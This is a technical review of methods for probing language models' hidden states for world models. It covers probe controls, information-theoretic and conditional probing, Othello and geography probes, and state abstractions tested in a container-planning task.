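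A short code shows that a probe can easily learn the label from the hidden states, but the language model may not be the reason. In another of Voita and Titov's experiments, the code for parts of speech was 462,000 bits long using the word vectors, 294,000 using an untrained layer and 192,000 using the trained layer. The untrained layer, which only mixed in information from other words, accounted for more than half of the reduction. Similarly, if a phrase in the text reveals the key's location, a probe can learn to predict the location from a few examples, and the code will be short. Researchers therefore have to compare the code length with the length the same probe achieves on an untrained network or on the words.

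### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should not restrict the probe at all. They take the purpose of probing to be an estimate of mutual information,

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*),

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label *T*, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty left once one knows the hidden state *R*. An imperfect probe makes the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is, so its estimate of the information is, in expectation, too low. The most accurate probe comes closest to the true value. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a hidden state that encodes the answer.

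They also reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, and they point out that memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the choice of control matters less, because randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, is equivalent to randomising the representations.

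Under Pimentel and colleagues' definition, a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the network, because a sentence's hidden states carry the same information as the sentence. Their measurements also showed that real probes are far from perfect. They compared the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's hidden states should contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors, because they also identify the word. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of 11 languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training probes on limited data, and they call for a proper definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

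Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply with a theory of usable information. They point out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, although nobody without the key could tell what it is about. Their alternative fixes a class of functions *V*, such as all linear probes, and measures the uncertainty that remains for the best function in the class:

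*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*) = the smallest average of −log *f*(*R*)[*Y*] over all *f* in *V*

Here *f*(*R*)[*Y*] is the probability that *f* assigns to the correct label *Y*. The usable information is *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*). If *V* contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains only linear probes, a network can create usable information by putting the input into a form that a linear probe can read more easily.

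Pimentel and colleagues are right about the quantity they define, but it cannot show whether a model tracked the key, because the text already determines where the key is. Restricting the probe turns this into a question about the network, but it also makes the choice of probe a hypothesis about how the network encodes the state. That hypothesis can be wrong, as it was for linear probes of black and white discs in Othello-GPT. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which class of probe is correct.

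### What the hidden state adds to a baseline

Researchers usually compare a probe on the hidden states with a probe on some baseline, such as word vectors. Hewitt and colleagues show that this can hide information when the two contain different parts of the answer. Their method, conditional probing, gives one probe the baseline *B* alone and another probe *B* together with the hidden state *h*. The result is the difference in performance:

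Perf([*B*; *h*]) − Perf([*B*; 0])

The zero stands for a vector of zeros, which keeps the two inputs the same length.

Suppose the key has moved in 40 of 100 texts. The baseline predicts the key's initial location. The hidden state encodes the new location if the key has moved, and otherwise encodes only that it has not moved.

| Input to the probe | Right on 40 moved keys | Right on 60 unmoved keys | Total |
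|---|---|---|---|
| Initial location | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Hidden state | 40 | 20, by guessing among three locations | 60 |
| Both | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The ordinary comparison gives 60 − 60 = 0, which wrongly suggests that the hidden state adds no information. The conditional comparison gives 100 − 60 = 40. A linear probe can combine the two inputs by giving the new location more weight than the initial one.

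In ELMo, usable information about parts of speech appeared to fall from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second under the usual comparison. After conditioning on the word vectors, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. About half of the apparent loss was information that the word itself supplies.

The method credits the hidden state with any useful information that the baseline lacks. If the baseline covers only the current sentence, a hidden state that merely copies words from an earlier sentence will appear to add information. A baseline for predicting the key's location should therefore include the key's initial location, the box most recently mentioned with it, and any other information a simple rule could use.

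### Conditions against trivial world models

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg build comparisons of this kind into their definition of a world model. In their notation, *f*₁ is the part of the network that turns the input *x* into a hidden state *z*, *f*₂ is the part that turns *z* into the output, and *g* is the probe. They add several terms, some to exclude cases where the definition holds for uninteresting reasons and others to specify how the world model relates to the output.

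| Term | Requirement | Applied to the key's location |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No map *h* as simple as *g* satisfies *h*(*x*) = *g*(*f*₁(*x*)) | A linear map from the words alone cannot give the location |
| Emergent | No map *h* as simple as *g* satisfies *h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = *g*(*z*) | The location cannot simply be read off the output |
| Causal | The world model determines some varying aspect of the output | Changing the encoded location changes what the model writes about the key |
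| Causally complete | The world model determines the whole output | Nothing else in the hidden state affects the next token |
| Local | The relationship holds for only some states of the world | The model tracks the key in texts about boxes but perhaps not in novels |

The condition for "emergent" matters when researchers probe just before the model answers a question. If the next token will be "Box B", the hidden state must contain "Box B" in some form, whether or not the model keeps a record of where things are. Testing the causal conditions requires interventions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that anyone will find a causally complete world model in a system like ChatGPT, and suspect that general-purpose models will have local ones at most.

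Checking whether a world model is learned can be tricky because the input and the hidden state may have different numbers of dimensions, and a linear map from the larger one has more weights to adjust. One suggested control, following Hewitt and Liang, is to send the input through a random function into the same space as the hidden states and train a probe on the result. If that probe fails, the network has probably done something nontrivial.

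Raw observations can contain enough information to reconstruct a system's full state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a theorem by Floris Takens that shows this for systems that change by a fixed rule. If a system has three variables and an observer records only one number at each step, then under mild conditions seven consecutive readings are enough to reconstruct the state, up to a smooth change of coordinates. In general, 2*n* + 1 readings are enough for *n* variables. A network that seems to have discovered the hidden variables may therefore only have stored its recent inputs in order.

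### Maps and timelines from word statistics

Their second example is that records of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of many things, including geography. Texts that mention Lyon tend to mention Paris and French, and those that mention Osaka tend to mention Tokyo and Japanese. This is directly relevant to the best-known probes for space and time.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for the death years of 37,539 historical figures and for several other sets of names. They scored the probes by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.911 for places and 0.835 for death years. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better.

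Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the probe, rather than the model, might have learned the map. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country but no representation of where countries are. A linear probe can still learn France's latitude as the weight on "is in France", Japan's as the weight on "is in Japan", and so on. It would then place every city at the centre of its country.

To separate the model's work from the probe's, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then tested them on that country's cities. For each city, they measured the share of all places that the probe put closer to the city's true position than it put the city itself. This error averages 0.5 for random predictions. For the largest model, it was 0.071 normally and 0.164 for countries left out of training. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong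 distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself encodes space, since features for larger regions could produce the same pattern.

Gurnee and Tegmark's study had no baseline of fixed word vectors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) had already used shuffled coordinates as a control for geographic probes. According to Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, that work also found BERT and GPT-2 no better than word vectors at locating cities, but Gurnee and Tegmark considered its models and set of cities too small. Barenholtz therefore ran the missing comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. He represented each name by the average of its words' fixed vectors, so no network processed the name. With these averages, *R*² was 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for death years.

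Llama 2 still did much better, mostly because it put places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, all the representations ordered places and people poorly. Much of the remaining gap came from identifying which place or person a name refers to. When Barenholtz used vectors with one entry per Wikipedia article, they matched the language model Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and the smallest Llama 2 on death years. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a reason why word statistics suffice. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and this is enough to produce vectors from which a linear probe can read coordinates.

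Llama 2 must still have learned these associations in training, because it receives only the tokens of a name. But the probes cannot distinguish a model that represents space from one that represents which words go together. Barenholtz's baseline is easy to apply to a story about boxes, and a good test can be designed so that the baseline fails. Averaging the word vectors discards their order, so "Move the key from Box A to Box B" and "Move the key from Box B to Box A" have the same average.

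### Changing what the commands mean

The hardest possibility to exclude is that the hidden states hold an orderly record of the text and the probe has learned to interpret it. To test for this, Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the network received five pairs of grids showing where the robot started and finished, but never the positions in between. By the end of training, 92.4 per cent of the programs it wrote for new pairs of grids were correct.

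Jin and Rinard probed a network for a robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of the robot, while the network wrote a program to control it. They then changed the meaning of the commands and worked out where the same programs would take the robot. They trained new probes to predict the new robot states from the same hidden states. If the hidden states recorded only the commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

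One alternative swapped left and right turns. The other reassigned all five commands, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. The table shows the probes' accuracy for the state after the latest command, averaged over the three properties.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
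| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the original meanings, so a plain list of commands cannot account for the whole score. About a fifth of the way through training, the network wrote the same useless program whatever the grids showed. Probes scored deceptively well in this period, but the advantage of the original meanings over the exchanged turns disappeared, as it should with a working control.

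The size of the gap does not measure how much of the work the network does. If left and right are swapped and there are no obstacles, the robot's path is a mirror image of the original. A probe can therefore work out the new state from the old one, which keeps the gap small even if the network represents the old state perfectly. Reassigning all the commands could instead make the gap larger, because four of the five commands now turn the robot, compared with two before. Its direction therefore changes more often and may be harder to predict from any record.

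Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, later worked out when such a comparison is fair. Let acc(*M*, *M*′) be the expected accuracy when the network trained under meanings *M* and the probe has to predict states under meanings *M*′. The alternative *M*′ is a valid baseline if

acc(*M*′, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*, *M*) and acc(*M*, *M*′) ≥ acc(*M*′, *M*).

The alternative meanings must be at least as easy to probe as the originals, both when the network was trained on the meanings being probed and when it was trained on the other set. If a probe still does better on the original meanings, what the network learned in training must have contributed. Researchers would normally have to train a second network to check these two conditions. For exchanged turns, symmetry makes this unnecessary if the programs and grids are random. A network trained in the mirrored world is the same network with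 the names of two commands swapped, so both conditions hold with equality. The smaller gap in the middle column is therefore more trustworthy.

Jin and Rinard acknowledge that the method is hard to use outside artificial worlds, because someone has to specify what the text would have been if the world had worked differently. Texts about boxes are artificial enough that researchers could reverse every move, so that "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6" transfers the contents of Box 6 to Box 2, and have the simulator compute a second set of labels. They would have to choose texts in which the reversed moves are also possible, and the original and reversed meanings would be only approximately symmetric for a model that had already learned ordinary English.

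## Which level of abstraction has the probe found?

Even a probe that passes every control may not show how much of the world state the model keeps. Li, Cao and Cheung argue that a task may require only part of that state, which limits what a failed or successful probe can show. In their example, a text describes objects in boxes, and a reader could remember where each object is or only how many objects each box holds. The counts are enough to answer questions about numbers, but not always to follow the next event.

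Suppose Boxes A and B hold one object each, Box C is empty, and the next sentence is "Move the key to Box C."

| Situation before the move | Counts before (A, B, C) | Counts after |
|---|---|---|
| Key in Box A, coin in Box B | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Coin in Box A, key in Box B | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

The counts are the same before the move and different after it, so a model that had stored only the counts could not update them. If the instruction were "Move the key from Box A to Box C", the counts would be enough. The wording of the instructions therefore affects how much a model has to store.

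If researchers fine-tune a model only on counting questions, a probe for the key's location may fail even though the model answers every question correctly. They might wrongly conclude that the model does not follow the text. If they fine-tune it on questions about locations, the same probe may succeed, but perhaps only because the training required the model to track locations. That success would not show that the model builds a full picture of every situation it reads about.

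### States, actions and rewards

To define what a task requires, Li, Cao and Cheung use concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. They describe a task in four parts:

- a set of states *S*
- a set of actions *A*
- a transition function *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.

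Researchers call this a Markov decision process, or MDP. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value *Q*∗(*s*, *a*) is the highest total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and chooses as well as possible afterwards:

*Q*∗(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*∗(*s*′, *a*′)

The sum is over all next states *s*′, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. Nothing is added after the task ends. The optimal policy π∗ picks the action with the highest *Q*∗ in each state.

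### Three rules for merging states

A state abstraction is a function φ that gives every state a label, merging states that get the same label. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) unified earlier methods for merging states in a framework with five types of abstraction. Li, Cao and Cheung use three of them, each of which allows φ(*s*₁) = φ(*s*₂) only under a certain condition.

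A dynamics-preserving abstraction requires, for every action *a* and every label *x*,

*R*(*s*₁, *a*) = *R*(*s*₂, *a*) and Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*₁, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*₂, *a*),

where both sums run over the states *s*′ that have the label *x*. Merged states must give the same rewards and lead to the same labels with the same probabilities. This abstraction can discard only facts that make no difference to rewards, now or later.

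A value-preserving abstraction groups states *s*₁ and *s*₂ together only if *Q*∗(*s*₁, *a*) = *Q*∗(*s*₂, *a*) for every action *a*. It keeps each action's value but can discard facts needed to predict the next state.

A policy-preserving abstraction requires only that the states it merges share an optimal action, π∗(*s*₁) = π∗(*s*₂). It can also discard the value of each action, including how far the agent is from finishing.

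Every dynamics-preserving abstraction is also value-preserving. If two states match in their rewards and in where each action leads, the best total reward from each action also matches, because it is the sum of those rewards. Every value-preserving abstraction is also policy-preserving, because states with the same action values have the same best action.

The other two types fall in between. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, explains that one keeps the value of each action under every policy, and the other keeps the best action and its value. The paper illustrates the differences with a small grid world. Each state has a position (X, Y), a colour and a counter, and the agent can change the colour or the counter for a penalty. Preserving all the action values required keeping X, Y and the colour, because the penalty for changing the colour depends on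 the current colour. Preserving the best action and its value required only X and Y, and preserving the best action alone required only X.

X is enough to choose the best action, but standard planning methods produced a worse policy when they treated all positions with the same X as one state. A model that keeps only the information it needs to choose the best action may therefore act perfectly but be unable to work out the policy again from that information.

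### An agent at the third of five containers

RePlace, the planning task of Li, Cao and Cheung, can illustrate which states each abstraction merges. An agent stands in front of a row of containers. It can move one step left or right, grab an object from the container in front of it, or put an object there. The reward is *r* for an action that completes the task, −*r* for any other legal action, and −(*r* + *r*′) for an illegal action. Li, Cao and Cheung require only that *r* and *r*′ be positive. The following example uses *r* = 1 and *r*′ = 2, and assumes that an illegal action changes nothing and that the task ends on completion.

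The agent has empty hands and is at the third of five containers, which is empty. To finish, the agent must hold the key and leave the coin where it is. The table gives the value of each action in four possible states. "Grab or put" covers every attempt to grab or put an object at the third container, all of which are illegal.

| State | First container | Key | Coin | Left | Right | Grab or put |
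|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bucket | Second | Fourth | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Renamed | Crate | Second | Fourth | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Coin farther | Bucket | Second | Fifth | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| Key farther | Bucket | First | Fourth | −1 | −3 | −4 |

The values for the original state are easy to check:

- **Left:** The agent moves left and grabs the key, for −1 + 1 = 0.
- **Right:** It moves right, takes two steps left and grabs the key, for −1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −2.
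- **Grab or put:** It pays 3 for the illegal action, then moves left and grabs the key, for −3 − 1 + 1 = −3.

If the key is in the first container, each plan takes one more step, so every value falls by 1, but the best action is still to move left. A policy-preserving abstraction can therefore merge "key farther" with the original state, while a value-preserving one must keep them separate.

Moving the coin to the fifth container changes none of the current values, because the coin is already where it should stay and the agent cannot reach it from the third container. A value-preserving abstraction can therefore merge "coin farther" with the original state. But the two states lead to different results if the agent moves right to the fourth container and tries to grab the coin. In the original state, the grab is legal but pointless. Grabbing the coin, putting it back, taking two steps left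 and grabbing the key gives −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −3. If the coin is in the fifth container, the grab is illegal, and the total is −3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −4. A dynamics-preserving abstraction must therefore keep the two states separate.

Calling the first container a crate instead of a bucket never changes what the agent can do or the reward it gets, so even an abstraction that preserves the dynamics can omit the name.

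| What the model keeps | States it can merge | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | None | 4 |
| Dynamics-preserving abstraction | Original and renamed | 3 |
| Value-preserving abstraction | Original, renamed and coin farther | 2 |
| Policy-preserving abstraction | All four | 1 |

A model that represented only the policy label could choose the right action in all four states, even if probes for the coin, the key and the container's name failed to distinguish those states. If the probe for the coin succeeded, the model would be representing more than the action values.

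### The levels must differ

Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that researchers should choose a task in which the abstractions at different levels have different state spaces. Otherwise, a successful probe cannot show whether the model tends to build a general world model or had to recover the state to choose its next action. A task in which the model only has to say where the key is would not qualify, because the best answer is identical to the state variable.

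The labels also need to vary independently in the texts, because a coarse label often helps to predict a finer one. Suppose the agent is always at the third container and must pick up a key that is equally likely to be in any of the five containers. Someone who knew nothing else would guess the key's location correctly 20 per cent of the time. The table shows how much knowing only the best next action would help.

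| Best next action | Possible locations of the key | Share of texts | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | First or second | 40% | Half |
| Grab the key | Third | 20% | All |
| Move right | Fourth or fifth | 40% | Half |

The overall accuracy would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 60 per cent. A probe with this score would be three times as accurate as guessing, even if the model encoded only its next move. Researchers should therefore measure how well the policy label predicts each state variable and use the result as a baseline.

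In this example, even 100 per cent accuracy would not show that the model had kept more than the action values, because the values of moving left and right identify the key's container. Probing for the coin's location would be a better test if that location varied independently of the key's and the agent did not need to move the coin.

### How much of an Othello board do the legal moves reveal?

Li, Cao and Cheung suggest that the Othello experiments fail this requirement. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) explains that training on random legal games teaches the network to give every legal move the same probability. The policy label for a position is therefore its set of legal moves. Li, Cao and Cheung argue that one can recover most of the board from this set, so the policy-preserving abstraction is almost the same as the full state. If so, a probe that reads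 the board may have found only what the network needs to choose a legal move.

The legal moves cannot always identify the board position, because there are far more positions than sets of legal moves. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) puts the number of legal positions at about 10²⁸. The players can fill only 60 squares, so there are at most 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, sets of legal moves. On average, billions of positions must share each set. If every position were equally likely, identifying one would take about 93 bits, and the legal moves could supply at most 60. Positions in random games are not equally likely, so these counts do not show how many squares can be inferred from the legal moves in practice.

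A small part of a board shows how the ambiguity arises. Suppose B3 is mine, C3 is yours and D3 is empty. I can play D3 because it traps C3 between two of my discs. A3, at the edge of the board, also holds a disc. If A2, A4, B2 and B4 are empty, the same moves are legal whichever player owns the disc on A3, so nobody could work out its owner from the legal moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such differences matter in trained networks. They took a network trained to predict moves in a million games and trained it further to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those on the true board. They describe the network as recovering "enough of" the board to calculate the legal moves.

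In another test, the researchers assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board and trained a network further on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and checked how consistently the resulting networks distinguished between two different boards. A score of 1 means the networks distinguished the boards perfectly, and 0 means the networks did not distinguish them at all.

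| Type of network | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

All five types of network were worse at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves than boards with different ones, which supports the view that they group positions partly by legal moves. But the scores in the middle column are well above zero, so the networks did not treat boards with the same legal moves as identical. The test used only the first ten moves of a game, and it measured how the networks generalised after further training rather than what a probe could read from their original hidden states.

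Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, used probes to address that second point. They trained their own Othello network and divided the squares in each position into those that affected the current legal moves and those that did not. Linear probes read the relevant squares better than the irrelevant ones at every layer, and the gap grew in later layers. The probes still read the irrelevant squares better than chance, which would be hard to explain if the network recorded only the current legal moves.

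Rofin and colleagues traced this to the training process. As a network learns to predict the next move, training can change the hidden state at a given point in the game in three ways. The change can improve the prediction made from that hidden state, or improve later predictions that use it through attention. It can also be a side effect of improving predictions by other routes, because the network uses the same weights at every position. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the effect of each on how the network represents a square. Positive numbers mean that training moved the representation towards its final form.

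| Source of the training signal | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later moves that use this hidden state | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared weights | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Predicting the next move had no clear effect on irrelevant squares, but the other two sources had a clear effect. This makes sense because a disc that does not affect the legal moves now may affect them a few turns later.

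The 99.6 per cent accuracy of the earlier linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also suggests that networks encode much more than which moves are currently legal. If a fifth of the squares had no effect on the legal moves, the error rate on those squares could be at most 2 per cent (0.4/0.2).

Li, Cao and Cheung are therefore probably wrong to treat the board as almost equivalent to the current legal moves. Their broader objection still has merit, because a network that predicts every move of a game eventually needs most of the board. Othello experiments can show that a network learns a state its training requires, but they are a poor test of whether it would also keep facts it never needs.

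### What replaces the reward when a model reads?

A language model reading a story receives no reward, so it is unclear how these definitions apply to it. Ignoring the reward does not work, because if every action in every state earned the same reward, an abstraction could give the whole world a single label and still count as dynamics-preserving. The rewards would match, and every action would lead to that label with probability 1. This abstraction preserves only the dynamics that affect rewards. In the container example, if the task did not require the coin to stay in place and illegal actions carried no extra penalty, the abstraction could ignore the coin.

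*Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by defining the dynamics-preserving abstraction with observations instead of rewards. States can be merged only if they produce the same observation and each action leads from them to the same distribution over merged states. For a language model, the observation could be the probability of each possible next token, and the action could be the token that follows. Two texts could then have the same label only if the model gave each possible continuation the same probability after both texts.

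A coarser abstraction would compare texts only by their next token. Vafa and colleagues use a similar rule when they group Othello boards by their legal next moves, and neither rule requires a reward. After the sentence "The key is in Box A and the coin is in Box B", the next word may be "Move" wherever the key is. Texts that put the key in different boxes could therefore have the same next-token label, but they would still need different labels under the stricter rule, because a later question might be about the key's location.

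We have reason to expect more detailed records of world state from a model trained on varied text than from one trained on a single task, because varied text can refer back to almost any fact. But if the text rarely refers to a particular kind of fact, the model can discard such facts with little effect on its predictions.

### More than one abstraction can fit

Each definition allows an abstraction to merge certain states but doesn't require it to. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a type of abstraction as the collection of functions that obey the same rule. A complete copy of the world state satisfies all three rules because it merges no states. Finding the best next action in a model's hidden states therefore doesn't show that the model keeps only a policy-preserving abstraction. Researchers also have to test for facts that the coarsest version would discard,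 such as the location of the coin.

The coarsest version may be ambiguous if two actions are equally good. Suppose the agent had to collect both the key, one step to its left, and the coin, one step to its right. Either order would take five actions. Always using "left" as the label would count half of the good choices as wrong. Researchers should instead include all the best actions in the label or avoid such ties.

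Exact equality is also a strict condition outside a small artificial world. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that no states can be merged if no two situations are exactly alike. They therefore study approximate abstractions, but these require a choice about where to divide states. If states may share a label when their values differ by no more than 1, a state worth −1 can share a label with a state worth 0 or with one worth −2. The three cannot all share one, because 0 and −2 differ by 2, so someone has to decide which states to group together.

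### Who solves the task?

Researchers need *Q*∗ or π∗ to create the value and policy labels, so they must solve the task before they can train the probes. Jong and Stone make a related point in a talk about merging states with the same best action: "discovering structure is harder than learning policies". Walsh and colleagues call the time needed to find some of these abstractions "daunting".

A computer can do this by brute force for a small artificial world. With five containers, two objects and the option of holding either object, there are 5 × 6 × 6 = 180 situations for each target. With ten objects, there are about 302 million (5 × 6¹⁰). An ordinary story has no list of possible states.

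*Q*∗ and π∗ also describe an ideal agent, whereas a language model may follow another strategy. If a model always searched from the left end of the row, a probe for the optimal next move could fail even though the model had a clear plan. Also probing for the model's own next action would help detect this. Li, Cao and Cheung expect to find the policy-preserving abstraction only in models that do the task well.

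Another option is to learn an abstraction instead of deriving it. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes programs that turn an agent's text history into a short list of facts. For a household task of finding and placing objects, the learned program recorded the agent's location, the places already searched, the target location, what the agent was carrying and the current stage of the task. The state had eight groups of fields, and hiding any one of seven of them significantly reduced the agent's success, by up to 36.1 percentage points. Such a list could suggest useful labels for a probe, but it would not identify the coarsest possible abstraction, because another program might succeed with fewer facts.

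Li, Cao and Cheung avoided most of these difficulties by keeping RePlace simple. They built its states from a few kinds of fact, so they could work out by hand which facts belong to each level before training any probes.

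## What did the experiment that separated the levels find?

Li, Cao and Cheung trained probes for the facts at each level of abstraction in RePlace. In language models fine-tuned on the task, the probes could recover where the agent was and what it should do next, but very little about what each container held. The researchers concluded that the models keep abstractions suited to the goal and drop a more general representation of the world. Some of their results support this conclusion much better than others.

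### The task and its texts

Each text describes a row of containers, what they hold and what they should hold at the end. The model has to write a list of actions for an agent that turns the initial arrangement into the desired one. The agent can move left or right, grab objects and put them down. It can carry several objects at once, and it should finish holding any object that the desired arrangement leaves out.

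The first of the two datasets, Gripper, fills boxes, baskets, crates and buckets with common English nouns. Its tasks take two to six actions. The texts are an even mixture of four kinds:

- a basic version
- one with rarer nouns, more varied wording, and objects described by colour and size
- one that leaves the model to infer which objects the agent should end up holding
- one that also lists actions already taken, so the model has to infer the current situation.

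The second dataset, Cook, uses TextWorld to set the same kind of task in six rooms, where the objects are food and movement is in four directions. TextWorld normally reports the new state after each action, which would make the task trivial, so Li and his co-authors removed these reports. Each dataset has 50,000 texts for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for testing.

### One prompt and its ten facts

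In Li, Cao and Cheung's example prompt, the agent starts at the third of five containers and has already moved one step left.

| Position | Container | Holds now | Should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bucket A | Car, key | Car |
| 2 (agent) | Basket A | Creature, letter | Creature |
| 3 | Basket B | Beer | Nothing |
| 4 | Crate A | Coat | Coat, beer |
| 5 | Basket C | Crown | Crown |

The desired situation mentions neither the key nor the letter, so the agent has to end up holding both. The shortest plan is to grab the letter, move left, grab the key, move right twice, grab the beer, move right and put the beer in Crate A. (At eight actions, the example is longer than the tasks in the dataset.)

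The table below lists the ten facts that the researchers probed, their values in this example, and the coarsest abstraction that needs each one.

| Fact | Value in the example | Coarsest level that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | Bucket A, Basket A, and so on | Full state |
| Current contents of each container | Car and key in the first, and so on | Dynamics-preserving |
| Desired contents of each container | Car in the first, and so on | Dynamics-preserving |
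| Objects to hold at the end | Key, letter | Dynamics-preserving |
| Agent's location | Second container | Value-preserving |
| Objects held now | None | Value-preserving |
| Objects at the agent's container | Creature, letter | Value-preserving |
| Containers still to visit, in order | This one, one left, one right, two right | Value-preserving |
| Next object to handle | Letter | Policy-preserving |
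| Where that object is | In the container beside the agent | Policy-preserving |

The value-preserving level includes the agent's location because a step left is illegal at the left end of the row. It also includes the containers still to visit because their number and distance determine how long the rest of the plan will take.

The proof that these facts determine every action's value simplifies by assigning the same penalty, *r*, to every legal mistake, but a step in the wrong direction carries a penalty of 2*r* because the agent also has to step back. The proof therefore does not quite establish that the facts are sufficient, though they are still a sensible description of what a planner needs.

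### Models, probes and the recovery rate

The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral in two ways. They either gave a model two worked examples in the prompt or fine-tuned it on 10,000 training texts by adjusting a small set of added weights. The table shows how often the models reached the desired situation on Gripper.

| Model | With worked examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.83% | 87.20% |
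| Llama 2 13B | 3.07% | 88.30% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.12% | 92.15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.36% | 89.14% |

To study the effect of pretraining, the experiment also included Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium, the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, and a 70-million-parameter network trained from scratch on RePlace. Phi-3-medium succeeded on 18.78 per cent of Gripper tasks with worked examples alone.

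The probes were two-layer neural networks. They took as input the last hidden state before the model wrote its next actions, from the sixth-to-last layer, which had worked best on the validation texts. For facts about particular objects or containers, a probe also received a vector for that item. For example, a probe testing whether the key was in the first container received the hidden state and a vector for "key", and output yes or no. Single-layer probes did about as well on most facts.

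Some facts are easier to guess than others, so Li, Cao and Cheung converted each probe's score *x* into a recovery rate:

max(*x* − *b*, 0)/(1 − *b*) × 100%

Here *b* is the score of a baseline that guesses labels at random, in proportion to how often they occur. If a probe scores 0.80 and the baseline 0.20, the recovery rate is 0.60/0.80 = 75 per cent. With a baseline of 0.60, the same probe would have a recovery rate of 0.20/0.40 = 50 per cent.

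This baseline is weaker than always giving the most common answer. If the agent's hands are empty in 70 per cent of texts and one other label covers the rest, random guesses in those proportions are right 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A probe that always answers "empty" uses no information from the model, but it is right 70 per cent of the time and so has a recovery rate of 0.12/0.42, or about 29 per cent.

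### What the probes could read

The table gives recovery rates on Gripper, in per cent.

| Fact | Llama 2 13B, prompted | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | Phi-3-medium, prompted | Small network, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | 21.14 | 18.02 | 39.61 | 16.81 |
| Current contents | 3.52 | 7.84 | 8.34 | 9.97 |
| Desired contents | 11.13 | 10.52 | 10.93 | 13.19 |
| Objects to hold at the end | 6.60 | 6.31 | 6.38 | 6.06 |
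| Agent's location | 16.82 | 97.51 | 75.73 | 93.18 |
| Objects held now | 31.97 | 29.21 | 28.69 | 27.38 |
| Objects at the agent's container | 43.95 | 90.86 | 42.57 | 74.28 |
| Containers still to visit | 0.00 | 58.71 | 8.45 | 13.59 |
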